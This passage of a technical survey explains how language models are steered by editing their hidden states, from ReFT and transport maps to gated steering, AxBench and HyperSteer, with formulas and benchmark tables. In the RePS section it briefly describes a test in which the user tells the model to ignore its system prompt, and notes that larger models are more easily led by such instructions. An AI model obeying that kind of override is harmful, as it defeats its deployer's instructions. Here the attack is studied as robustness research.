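These replies address training length and test-data leakage, but nobody retuned LoRA under the same rules. Copied baseline scores can vary widely. On RTE, a small GLUE dataset, published scores for same-sized LoRAs on RoBERTa-base were 75.3 in one source and 86.6 in another. LoReFT scored about 79 to 80, which beats the first score but not the second. The second source used a very different tuning procedure and may have used test results to pick its best training epoch. The 2024 comparisons are good evidence that very small edits can work, but weaker evidence that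 they beat a well-tuned LoRA.

### How much does the dependence on h contribute?

One experiment in *ReFT* isolates the benefit of computing the edit from the input by removing terms from the formula and retraining on the arithmetic tasks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Edit | What it does | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + Rᵀb | Adds a fixed vector | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | Overwrites coordinates with fixed values | 37.1 | 47.4 |
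| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | Adds computed amounts | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h) | LoReFT without orthonormal rows | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The full edit beat the fixed vector by 11 points on the smaller model and 10 on the larger one. It has twice as many parameters, but these can't explain the whole gain, because overwriting coordinates with fixed values scored 6 to 8 points higher than adding a fixed vector with the same number of parameters. The new values are constant, but the change still depends on h because it has to cancel the old ones.

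The last three edits scored within 0.6 points of one another on both models, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs. This is expected, because all three formulas can represent the same set of maps. The orthonormal rows make LoReFT easier to interpret and to combine with other edits, but did not make it more accurate here. All five versions used settings tuned for LoReFT, so the fixed vector might do somewhat better with settings tuned for it.

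### RED, LoFiT and JoLA

Other researchers tried different restrictions on the map. RED (representation editing), published two months before LoReFT, multiplies each entry of h by a learned number and adds another:

s × h + b,

where s and b have d entries each and the multiplication goes entry by entry. RED acts on every token in every layer. On Llama-2 7B it has 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 parameters, about as many as the LoReFT edit for instruction following, which used rank 4 in only four layers.

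RED can change all d entries at once, so its rank can be far higher than LoReFT's, but its change to each entry depends only on that entry. In the rank-1 example, RED could double the second entry but could not use it to set the first. This limit is strange because the residual stream has no preferred axes. At equal size, RED won 81.7% of its instruction-following comparisons and LoReFT won 85.6%. Their GLUE scores differed by at most 0.2 points.

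In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) selected attention heads instead of tokens. They first learned which heads mattered most for a task, then trained an offset vector for each one. The offsets are the same for every input, so LoFiT is closer to the truthfulness edits of Li and colleagues than to LoReFT, although its vectors are trained on the task loss.

*Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) combined these two stages in a method called JoLA, which learns which heads to edit at the same time as the edits themselves. It also learns whether to add an offset to a head's output, scale the output, or do both. Scaling multiplies each entry of the output by a factor, as in RED, so the size of the change depends on the input.

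### Later evidence on reasoning

Two 2025 studies that propose rivals to ReFT support the finding that ReFT struggles with written-out reasoning. In *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, a ReFT-tuned model wrote the opening steps of solutions to 100 GSM8K problems, and the unedited model then finished each solution ten times. The unedited model did slightly worse with short ReFT openings than when it worked alone, and the gap grew with longer openings.

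This suggests that the edits damage the reasoning near the start of the solution and that later steps build on the mistakes. It counts against the idea that the edits simply fade as the answer gets longer, because the opening would then be the strongest part of the solution and should help the unedited model.

*Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a similar weakness outside mathematics. Models trained with ReFT on commonsense questions with written-out reasoning scored between 58.6 and 66.0 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. In 2024, two of the same models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, had scored 82.3 and 87.5 on that dataset with LoReFT when they answered directly. The newer training set was about a third as large, so the reasoning steps may explain only part of the difference.

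### DiReFT and LoRA at equal size

In 2024, LoReFT's most striking advantage was that it used 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. By 2026, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues were comparing ReFT with a much smaller LoRA. They used DiReFT, the version of ReFT they had found most effective, at rank 16, and LoRA at rank 1, which has roughly as many parameters. They trained Llama models on Tülu-3, a general instruction dataset, and averaged the scores on several benchmarks.

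| Model and method | Edits on prompt only | Edits on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DiReFT rank 16 | 49.3 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA rank 1 | 46.5 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DiReFT rank 16 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, LoRA rank 1 | 16.6 | 17.7 |

DiReFT led by about three points on the larger model, while results on the smaller one were mixed. A higher rank helped LoRA most on the smaller model, where LoRA scored 19.8 at rank 64 with prompt-only edits, compared with 18.0 for DiReFT at the same rank. ReFT therefore still performs well against LoRA for its size, though the earlier gap in parameter counts was partly due to the large LoRA baselines.

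On the 8-billion-parameter model, editing only the prompt scored lower than editing all tokens in seven of the eight settings, and five of these differences were statistically significant. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues nevertheless summarise the comparison as showing no significant difference. For answers of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, prompt-only DiReFT controlled length less well than DiReFT on all tokens, while prompt-only LoRA kept its effect. Prompt-only edits to the residual stream therefore seem to weaken with length, at least in very long texts.

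### Why edit only the prompt?

Fixed vectors can do less damage when they are applied to fewer tokens. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* adopted ReFT's choice of positions and trained steering vectors for the first two and last two prompt tokens. On a short version of GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B solved 97% of the problems without steering, 6.6% with vectors on every token, and 78.2% with vectors on only those four prompt tokens.

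The four-token vectors also scored higher than rank-4 LoReFT on AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards a concept, although the LoReFT scores came from an earlier paper. The vectors worked less well in long prompts. With about 1,000 tokens of context, the two smaller models tested were steered better overall when the vectors acted on every token.

Prompt-only edits are also faster to run for many users at once. A company might give each customer a personal edit and process their requests together on the same GPU. The model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which keeps the GPU busy, and extra calculations at this stage add little time. It generates the answer one token at a time, and loading a different edit for every customer at each step requires a lot of memory traffic. With 512 different edits on Llama 3.1 70B, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues measured 1.9 times as many tokens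 per second for prompt-only DiReFT as for ordinary LoRA. Prompt-only LoRA reached 1.87 times, so nearly all of the gain came from not editing the generated tokens.

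## Maps computed from activation statistics, and rules for when to apply them, 2023–2025

Fitting LoReFT requires computing gradients through the model, while a difference in means requires only recorded hidden states. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers extended this gradient-free approach from constant vectors to affine maps computed from more statistics of those states than the two means. They also developed rules for which tokens to edit and by how much.

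### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes hidden states so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept. Researchers can use it to stop a system from using a person's gender, for example, or to measure how much a model relies on a piece of information by removing it. *LEACE* (2023) proved that, for convex losses such as cross-entropy, linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average hidden state.

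Many affine maps make the averages equal, including the useless one that turns every state into zero. LEACE is the one that changes the states least, measured by mean squared distance:

h − W⁺PW(h − m),

where m is the average of all the hidden states. The formula has three steps:

1. W whitens h − m, which means rescaling the data so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. P keeps only the part of the whitened state that correlates with the concept.
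3. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from h.

For a yes/no concept, P keeps at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, so the edit has rank one.

Suppose hidden states have two entries, (c + t, t). The concept c is +1 or −1 equally often, and t is an unrelated quantity with mean 0 and variance 1. The states (3,2) and (1,2) both have t = 2 and differ only in the concept. In this case, LEACE replaces the first entry with the second, so both states become (2,2). Setting the first entry to zero would also hide the concept, but it would remove t from that entry too, and the mean squared change would be 2 instead of 1.

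The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a nonlinear one may still detect the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even a linear score can still rank members of one class above members of the other more often than chance.

### From erasing to steering

Erasing a concept doesn't push a model towards either side of it. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that a model that can't distinguish toxic text from harmless text might even write toxic text more often. They looked for the smallest affine change that moves the states of one class (the source) and leaves those of the other (the target) unchanged.

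If only the averages have to match, the answer is the difference in means, so the result gives that steering vector a mathematical justification. But adding a constant doesn't change how the source states are spread around their average. Singh and colleagues' second map, MiMiC, also matches the covariance, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together:

M(h − source average) + target average, with M = A^(−½)(A^½ B A^½)^½ A^(−½).

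A and B are the source and target covariance matrices. If they are equal, M is the identity matrix and MiMiC only adds the difference in means.

M is a full d × d matrix, so every entry of h can influence every other. The derivation assumes that both covariance matrices have full rank. For d = 4,096, full rank requires at least 4,097 examples of each class, and each matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. If both classes follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, MiMiC is also the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least total movement. Otherwise, it matches the averages and covariances, but the distributions can still differ in other ways.

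### Transport for each neuron separately

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoided the large covariance matrices by treating each neuron, or single entry of the activation, as a separate problem. For two Gaussian distributions, the transport map for one neuron is

T(a) = target mean + (target spread / source spread) × (a − source mean),

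where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose that a neuron has mean 1 and spread 2 on toxic text, and mean 5 and spread 1 on harmless text. The map is then T(a) = 5 + ½(a − 1).

- The value 3 is one source spread above the source mean. It goes to 6, one target spread above the target mean.
- The value −1 is one source spread below the source mean. It goes to 4.

A difference in means would add 4 to both, giving 7 and 3, which are each two target spreads from the target mean.

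Linear-AcT sorts the recorded values from each set, pairs them in order from smallest to largest, and fits a straight line to the pairs by least squares, rather than using this Gaussian formula directly. With source values −1, 1 and 3 and target values 4, 5 and 6, the slope is ½ and the line is the same as above. When the two distributions have different shapes, the pairs don't lie on a line, and the fitted slope is smaller than the ratio of the spreads.

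Linear-AcT scales and shifts each entry of the hidden state, as RED does, but it computes the scales and shifts instead of training them. It fits the layers in order and runs the model again after each one, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at the next. To suppress a behaviour, it normally edits only values within the range seen in the source examples. Without this limit, the user can merge the map into the model's linear layers and run the model at its usual speed.

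The user can apply the map at partial strength λ, which gives (1 − λ)a + λT(a). If T maps 3 to 6, for example, λ = ½ moves 3 to 4.5. Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether λ = 1 is a good default by making Gemma2-2B write about seven concepts, such as football and churches. They fitted each map on 700 sentences about the concept and 700 others. Linear-AcT worked best near λ = 1, where a judge model found the concept in a median of 87% of the texts. The difference in means worked best at about 2.5 times its computed length.

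In other tests, matching the spread added little. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.17% to 0.56%, and a difference in means fitted layer by layer in the same way cut it to 0.54%. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 33.2% with Linear-AcT and to 32.9% with the difference in means. The transport map's main benefit therefore seems to be that its default strength needs less tuning.

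### What a computed fit gains and loses

| Map | Statistics used | Form | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Two averages | Constant | The two sets differ only in their averages |
| LEACE | Class averages and overall covariance | Rank one for a yes/no concept | Later layers use the concept linearly |
| MiMiC | Two averages and two covariances | Full matrix | Both covariances have full rank |
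| Linear-AcT | Sorted values of each neuron | Diagonal matrix plus a constant | Neurons can be treated separately, and a line fits each one |

These formulas are quick to compute because they need only forward passes and some matrix algebra. All except MiMiC can work with a few hundred examples or fewer. The formulas also come with exact guarantees that gradient descent on a task loss doesn't provide, such as LEACE's proof that linear classifiers will fail.

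The guarantees apply to hidden states, however, not to the text the model generates. A map fitted to activation statistics may alter information that later layers ignore, a problem that REMEDI's training avoids. It also reproduces any accidental difference between the two sets of texts, such as length or topic. The user can compensate by comparing outputs at several layers and strengths, but the statistics still determine the map's direction and shape.

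Another problem is that these steering maps are meant only for source states. In the neuron example, a harmless token might already have the target average of 5, and the map would move it to 7. Singh and colleagues' formulas avoid this by assuming that the class of each text is known, but in practice the class has to be detected.

### CAST: a threshold on the prompt

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which uses two vectors. The behaviour vector is an ordinary steering vector, for example one that makes the model refuse. The condition vector represents the kind of prompt that should trigger the steering. CAST adds the behaviour vector only if the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the condition vector passes a threshold. This similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With the condition vector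 (0,1) and a threshold of 0.7, CAST would edit the state (3,4), whose similarity is 0.8, but not (4,3), whose similarity is 0.6.

CAST checks the condition only once, while the model processes the prompt, so it can't respond to a problem that first appears in the answer. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later step.

The condition vector comes from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. The user must choose the layer to check, the similarity threshold, and whether the edit applies above or below that threshold. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* describes the method as highly sensitive to these choices. In their own implementations, *PatchBench* (2026) searched thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and *C-ΔΘ* (2026) searched the first 15 layers.

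### A logistic gate for each token

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) replaces the yes/no decision with a number between 0 and 1 for every token and layer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, compute this gate as

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·h + b)),

and use it to mix the original state with an edited one:

(1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h).

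T can be any steering map. If g(h) is 0.25, the state moves a quarter of the way to T(h). The gate has d + 1 parameters per layer, and fitting it takes four steps:

1. Collect 32 source texts that show the unwanted behaviour and 32 control texts that the edit should leave alone.
2. Run the model on them and average each text's hidden states over its tokens.
3. Reduce each average to five numbers, using the directions in which the averages vary most. With only 64 examples and over a thousand dimensions, a classifier could otherwise separate the two sets using noise.
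4. Train a logistic classifier on these numbers to tell source from control, and convert it back into a vector θ with d entries.

Averaging over tokens avoids having to label which words make a text toxic, but the gate must then classify single tokens after being trained only on whole texts.

The control texts can differ from the target texts. In one demonstration, the source texts were about bananas, the targets were refusals, and the controls were sentences on other subjects. The model was then given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. When edited with an ungated difference in means, it began writing about computer code. With the gate, it continued the story, even though the edit was set to twice the strength.

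The main test used prompts that tend to produce toxic text. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues reported the lowest toxicity reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The table gives average toxicity in percent. LinEAS is a successor to Linear-AcT that trains the maps in all layers together to match the target distributions.

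| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Difference in means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference in means with logistic gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with logistic gate | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| LinEAS and ReLU gate trained together | 5.2 | 1.6 | 12.9 |

The gate reduced toxicity for every method and model it was paired with, including Li and colleagues' truthfulness method, which is not in the table. It also beat AlphaSteer, a method for steering refusals, on all three models. CAST did better than the plain difference in means on both Qwen models but much worse on Gemma 2.

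Training the gate and the map together helped on Gemma 2 but not on the Qwen models. Joint training needs an extra penalty for changing the control texts. Without it, the gate settled near 1 for every token, because the rest of the loss did not penalize keeping it open.

The gate depends on the two sets being linearly separable. If they aren't, its output stays near 0.5 and the method becomes ordinary steering at about half strength. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) later compared the gate with CAST under a similar limit on damage and found a smaller advantage. On Gemma-3 4B, 3.5% of outputs were toxic with the logistic gate and 3.7% with CAST, but on Qwen-3 1.7B the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. Both *GAPS* and *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describe CAST as checking the current hidden state at each step, so *GAPS* may not have tested the original rule, which checks only the prompt.

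### Scaling the activations that are already there

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, lengthened, shortened or reversed activation vectors instead of adding a new direction to them. Their simplest method learns one scalar for each layer and token position, which ties it to prompts of a fixed length. DynScalar removes this restriction by computing the scalar from the activation:

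h(1 + βα), with α = g·h / |h|.

Here g is a learned vector, shared by all positions at a layer, and β sets the overall strength and sign. If g = (1,0), h = (3,4) and β = 1, then α = 3/5 and h becomes (4.8, 6.4). The edit can strengthen or weaken concepts already present in an activation, but it cannot add new ones.

DynScalar learns g by gradient descent on the model's output rather than fitting it in closed form. Its loss rewards switching between a correct and a wrong answer, and penalises large parameters and changes to the probabilities of other words. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, with one site in each of the 48 layers, scalars use 912 parameters, DynScalar uses 76,800, and steering vectors use about 1.46 million.

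Stoehr and colleagues tested the methods on GPT2-Small with prompts that state a wrong capital city and then ask for the capital. A perfect score on their measure is zero. On new prompts of the same form, DynScalar scored −0.30, compared with −0.12 for steering vectors and −1.57 for fixed scalars. When the wording changed, DynScalar fell to −2.10 and steering vectors to −2.16, so computing the scalar from the activation barely helped the edit transfer to new wording.

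*Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (Wang, Yang and Peng, 2025) introduces SADI, which needs no gradient training. SADI records activations for about 150 pairs of correct and incorrect answers and finds the K elements that differ most, on average, between the two. On a new input, it multiplies these elements by 1 + δ and leaves the rest unchanged. On seven multiple-choice tasks, it raised Llama2-7B-Chat's average accuracy from 64.9% to 70.1% when applied to attention heads, compared with 68.4% for a difference in means.

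To check whether input dependence mattered, Wang and colleagues kept the selected heads but added a fixed vector to them. Accuracy on StoryCloze, a test of choosing story endings, fell from 79.8% to 69.4%. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell only from 53.0% to 52.6%.

SADI can also make a model much worse. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, accuracy ranged from 78.8% to zero depending on the strength of the edit and the number of attention heads edited. When applied to hidden states, SADI doubled accuracy on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but the score for truthful and informative written answers fell from 66.5 to 25.4.

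In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) select single entries instead of whole heads. Their method, AUSteer, counts how often an entry is higher for the good answer than for the bad one. If an entry is higher in 90 of 100 pairs, AUSteer multiplies it by 1 + 0.9α, where α is a global strength. If it is lower in 90 pairs, the factor is 1 − 0.9α. Counting pairs avoids favouring late layers, where activations tend to be larger.

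AUSteer changed at most 100 entries. On Gemma2-9B, its average accuracy on five reasoning and arithmetic tasks was 84.0%, compared with 82.1% for SADI and 78.2% without steering. Replacing the scaling with a fixed vector reduced AUSteer's average to 82.1%.

Scaling can move a negative entry in the wrong direction. Suppose that good answers tend to have higher values of an entry and its current value is −2. Doubling it gives −4, which is further from the values in good answers. A transport map would move the entry towards those values, because it also uses the target mean.

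### Gates for individual entries

CAST and DSAS select which tokens to edit, but apply the whole steering vector to each one. Some entries of the vector may carry no information about the behaviour, and the hidden state may already have suitable values at others. GAPS, by Fereidouni and colleagues, adds two gates that can switch off individual entries of the vector.

The first is fixed in advance. For each entry, it measures how often a source example has a higher value than a target example, and keeps the entry only if that fraction is far enough from one half. With 700 examples of each kind, the fraction has to be below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

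The second gate allows an edit only if the entry's current value is more likely under a Gaussian fitted to its source values than under one fitted to its target values. In the earlier example, the source has mean 1 and spread 2, and the target has mean 5 and spread 1. The gate allows an edit to the value 3, which is about twice as likely under the source. It blocks an edit to 5, which is about fifteen times as likely under the target, and this solves the problem of moving harmless values. But above about 9.3 the gate allows edits again, because the source's wider spread makes extreme values more likely under the source than under the target.

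On Gemma-3 4B, 6.5% of the unedited model's outputs were toxic. Within the same limit on damage, the logistic gate alone lowered this share to 3.5%, and adding both gates to it lowered the share to 0.5%. On Qwen-3 1.7B, adding both gates lowered the share from 4.1% to 2.3%, and adding only the second lowered it to 1.9%. In a test of removing concepts from text, the gates helped Gemma-3 more than Qwen-3. The second gate, which checks the current value, did better than the first in seven of eight comparisons, so most of the gain came from that check.

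The second gate is built on the assumption that unwanted and wanted text are equally common. In ordinary use, nearly all text may be harmless, in which case a better-calibrated gate would require stronger evidence before allowing an edit. Fereidouni and colleagues suggested adjusting the assumed proportions to the setting but did not test this. Their gates are also trained only on recorded activations, unlike some 2026 gates trained on completions.

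## Learned edits compared with prompting, and edits generated from instructions, 2025–2026

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested steering methods on different tasks: LoReFT on reasoning and GLUE, transport maps on toxicity, and CAST on refusals. It was therefore impossible to tell from the scores which method steered best, or whether any of them beat a well-written prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods with each other and with prompting on one task. Prompting performed best, by a wide margin on the larger model. Researchers then tried to match prompting by improving how the edits were trained, or by using networks that take an instruction as input, as a prompted model does, and output an edit.

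### How AxBench scores a method

In AxBench, a steered model has to answer an ordinary request and include an unrelated concept in its answer. It might have to recommend drawers for clothes while using scientific terms about research findings.

The concepts come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. A language model labels each feature based on texts in which it is active. AxBench uses 500 of these labels for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

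Testing a method on one concept takes four steps:

1. Draw ten new requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions.
2. Let the steered model answer them at several strengths, in at most 128 tokens each.
3. Have GPT-4o mini give each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept expression (c), for following the request (i) and for fluency (f), and take the harmonic mean.
4. Choose the best strength on five of the requests and report the score on the other five.

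The harmonic mean is 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or zero if any of the three scores is zero. Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. An otherwise perfect answer that leaves out the concept gets zero, and so does a text that repeats the concept but ignores the request, so a method can't score well by steering very weakly or very strongly.

### What the first scores overturned

These are the scores for the concepts from layer 20 of each model:

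| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text before the request | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Hidden states in four layers, at rank 4 | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| ReFT-r1 | One layer, with a trained vector | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | One layer, with a computed vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | One layer, with a dictionary vector | 0.151 | 0.191 |

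On the 2B model, LoReFT almost tied with prompting and scored slightly higher on the layer-10 concepts, at 0.701 to 0.698. On the 9B model, prompting led by about 0.3. A likely reason is that larger models follow instructions better, which improves the results of prompting but not of edits.

The results for sparse autoencoders attracted the most attention. Many interpretability researchers had expected them to be better for controlling models than older methods, since each feature is supposed to isolate one concept. A simple difference in means did better on both models, even though the benchmark took its concepts from the autoencoders' own features.

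AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The difference in means was among the best at detection but steered poorly, so a direction that accurately separates two kinds of text may still be a poor one for steering. Hernandez and colleagues had avoided fitting REMEDI as a classifier for the same reason.

The comparison was slightly uneven, because the other methods were trained on the 144 examples and the autoencoder features were not. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the result, arguing that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines, and treats successful steering as evidence that a feature's label is correct. Wrong labels, rather than poor directions, may partly explain the original weak result, because AxBench scores a mislabelled feature on a concept it does not represent.

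Another problem is that GPT-4o mini both wrote the training examples and judges the results, as *Steerable by Design* (2026) notes. A trained edit could score higher by imitating its style. To check the judging, *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) scored AxBench outputs with models from three companies. Agreement was high overall (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but only 0.33 for texts from steering trained on preferences, where the concept may be subtler. GPT-4o mini also agreed fairly well with a human annotator, with a correlation of about 0.70 on 50 outputs, half of them from AxBench. The ranking of the methods is therefore probably sound where the gaps are large, but a gap as small as that between 0.731 and 0.722 means little.

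### ReFT-r1: one vector for detecting and steering

The AxBench researchers also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector w to do both jobs. For each token, it computes a detection score,

a = ReLU(h·w),

and during training it adds w to the hidden states, multiplied by the average of the k highest scores in the text. Suppose that four tokens have the scores 6, 4, 1 and 0, and that k is 2. The strength is then 5, and every hidden state h becomes h + 5w.

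The training loss has two parts. The next-token loss on texts that contain the concept pushes w towards a direction that makes the model write about the concept. A penalty on all scores outside the top k, here the 1 and the 0, pushes w towards a direction that is active on only a few tokens, which makes w useful as a detector.

At inference, the user replaces ReFT-r1's computed strength with a chosen number α, so the edit becomes h + αw for every token and every text. Descriptions of ReFT-r1 disagree because some are based on the training formula, which is adaptive, and others on its use at inference, where it adds a constant vector. The AxBench scores are for the constant vector, so ReFT-r1's lead over the difference in means comes from how w was trained, not from any response to the input.

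### RePS: training on preferences

The trained edits in AxBench all used the next-token loss, which raises the probability of answers that contain the concept. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued that this loss is incomplete, because developers tune chat models on preferences between answers. Their method, RePS (reference-free preference steering), uses pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without.

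An earlier method of this kind, BiPO, compares the steered model's probabilities with those of the unedited model, which keeps the steered model close to the original. This is a disadvantage when the wanted answer is one that the original would almost never write, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. RePS drops the comparison and trains the edit to increase the margin

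β × (log-probability per token of the concept answer) − (log-probability per token of the plain answer).

The weight β is the difference between the two answers' total log-probabilities in the unedited model, with a minimum of 1. If the plain answer has a log-probability of −40 and the concept answer −90, β is 50. Training therefore puts more weight on the concept answer when the unedited model is less likely to produce it.

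The second half of the loss trains the same vector for removal. It applies the edit

h − (ReLU(h·w) / |w|²) w

and rewards the model for preferring the *plain* answer. With w = (2,0), this edit turns the state (3,4) into (0,4) and leaves (−3,4) alone, because only the first state has a positive component along w. A constant vector thus learns partly through an input-dependent edit that no longer appears when the vector is used.

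Wu and colleagues trained several kinds of edit with both losses. They sampled a new strength for each training example so that the edits would work across a range of strengths. The Gemma-2 scores are again for layer 20. The scores for Gemma-3 12B and 27B are based on 100 concepts and answers of up to 768 tokens.

| Edit and loss | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
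| Constant vector, next-token loss | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Constant vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoReFT, next-token loss | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

RePS improved the constant vector on every model, but other improvements in training helped more. On the 9B model, a constant vector trained with the ordinary loss scored 0.788, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1 and 0.322 for the difference in means, although all three make the same kind of edit. Much of that improvement probably came from the sampled strengths and a search over 72 combinations of settings. Training with RePS's preference loss instead of the ordinary loss added another 0.104.

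The table also gives mixed evidence for input-dependent edits. LoReFT beat both the constant vector and prompting on the 2B model, but it fell behind the constant vector on the 9B model and nearly failed on the 27B model. This decline may have more to do with where LoReFT acts than with its formula. LoReFT acts only on the prompt tokens, while the constant vector also acts on the generated tokens, and the Gemma-3 answers could be six times as long. The researchers add that a wider search over settings might have helped LoReFT and LoRA on the larger models.

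The same vectors can suppress a concept when applied with a negative strength. A prompt that forbids the concept worked better in ordinary conversations, but the vectors worked better when the user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt. Under this attack, the best prompt on the 27B model scored 0.275 for suppression and the RePS vector scored 0.734. Larger models were easier to attack, presumably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

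### HyperSteer: writing the edit from an instruction

RePS still needs a training run for every concept, which prompting does not. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a single hypernetwork to turn a sentence describing a concept into a steering vector. They used about 16,000 concept descriptions from AxBench, each with 72 requests and example answers.

HyperSteer's hypernetwork is a transformer that starts as a copy of the steered model without some of the later layers. It takes the description as input, and a small network turns the hypernetwork's last hidden state into a vector with d entries. HyperSteer adds this vector to the steered model's hidden states at layer 20. Training updates all of the hypernetwork's weights to minimise the next-token loss on the example answer, while the steered model stays frozen. Yang and colleagues group HyperSteer with FLAS, which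 uses a description to generate a multi-step flow instead of a vector.

The three variants differ in what the hypernetwork can read:

- **No context.** It reads only the description, so a given concept always produces the same vector.
- **In-context learning.** It reads the description followed by the user's request, as one text.
- **Cross-attention.** It reads the description and also looks up the steered model's hidden states for the request.

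Cross-attention works like ordinary attention, except that the queries come from one network and the keys and values from another. At each layer, the hypernetwork computes a query from each of its own states, compares it with keys computed from the steered model's layer-20 states, and sums the corresponding values, weighted by how well each key matches. If the description is "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and the user asks for an explanation of how to sort lists, the hypernetwork could take information from the steered model's state at "sort" and produce a vector suited to code about sorting.

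| Variant | 2B, known concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, known concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| In-context learning | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

For known concepts, which were in the training data but were tested with new requests, cross-attention matched prompting on both models. On the 2B model, it also improved on the no-context variant by much more than in-context learning did, although cross-attention and in-context learning both had access to the request. The steered model's own representation of the request therefore seems to matter, not just the request's words.

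HyperSteer's edit is less flexible than LoReFT's in that it doesn't depend on the token being processed. HyperSteer computes one vector for each pair of description and request and adds it at every token position. Sun and colleagues also found that the vectors for one concept were very similar across requests.

### Why new concepts are harder for HyperSteer

The cross-attention hypernetwork's score dropped from 0.742 on known concepts to 0.608 on new ones in the 2B model. Prompting scored slightly higher on the new concepts, so they were not harder. The drop must come from the hypernetwork, which had learned some of its 16,000 concepts individually and only partly learned the general relation between descriptions and vectors.

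Two further results support this explanation. Each doubling of the number of training concepts raised the score on new concepts by about the same amount. In a smaller test with ten concepts, increasing the hypernetwork from 2 to 20 layers raised the score on new concepts from 0.549 to 0.623, but the score on known ones only from 0.707 to 0.733. A hypernetwork needs more depth to produce a vector for an unfamiliar description than to reproduce one it learned in training.

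Even so, 0.608 is better than ReFT-r1's 0.509 and worse than LoReFT's 0.722. Both of those methods used a separate training run for each concept.

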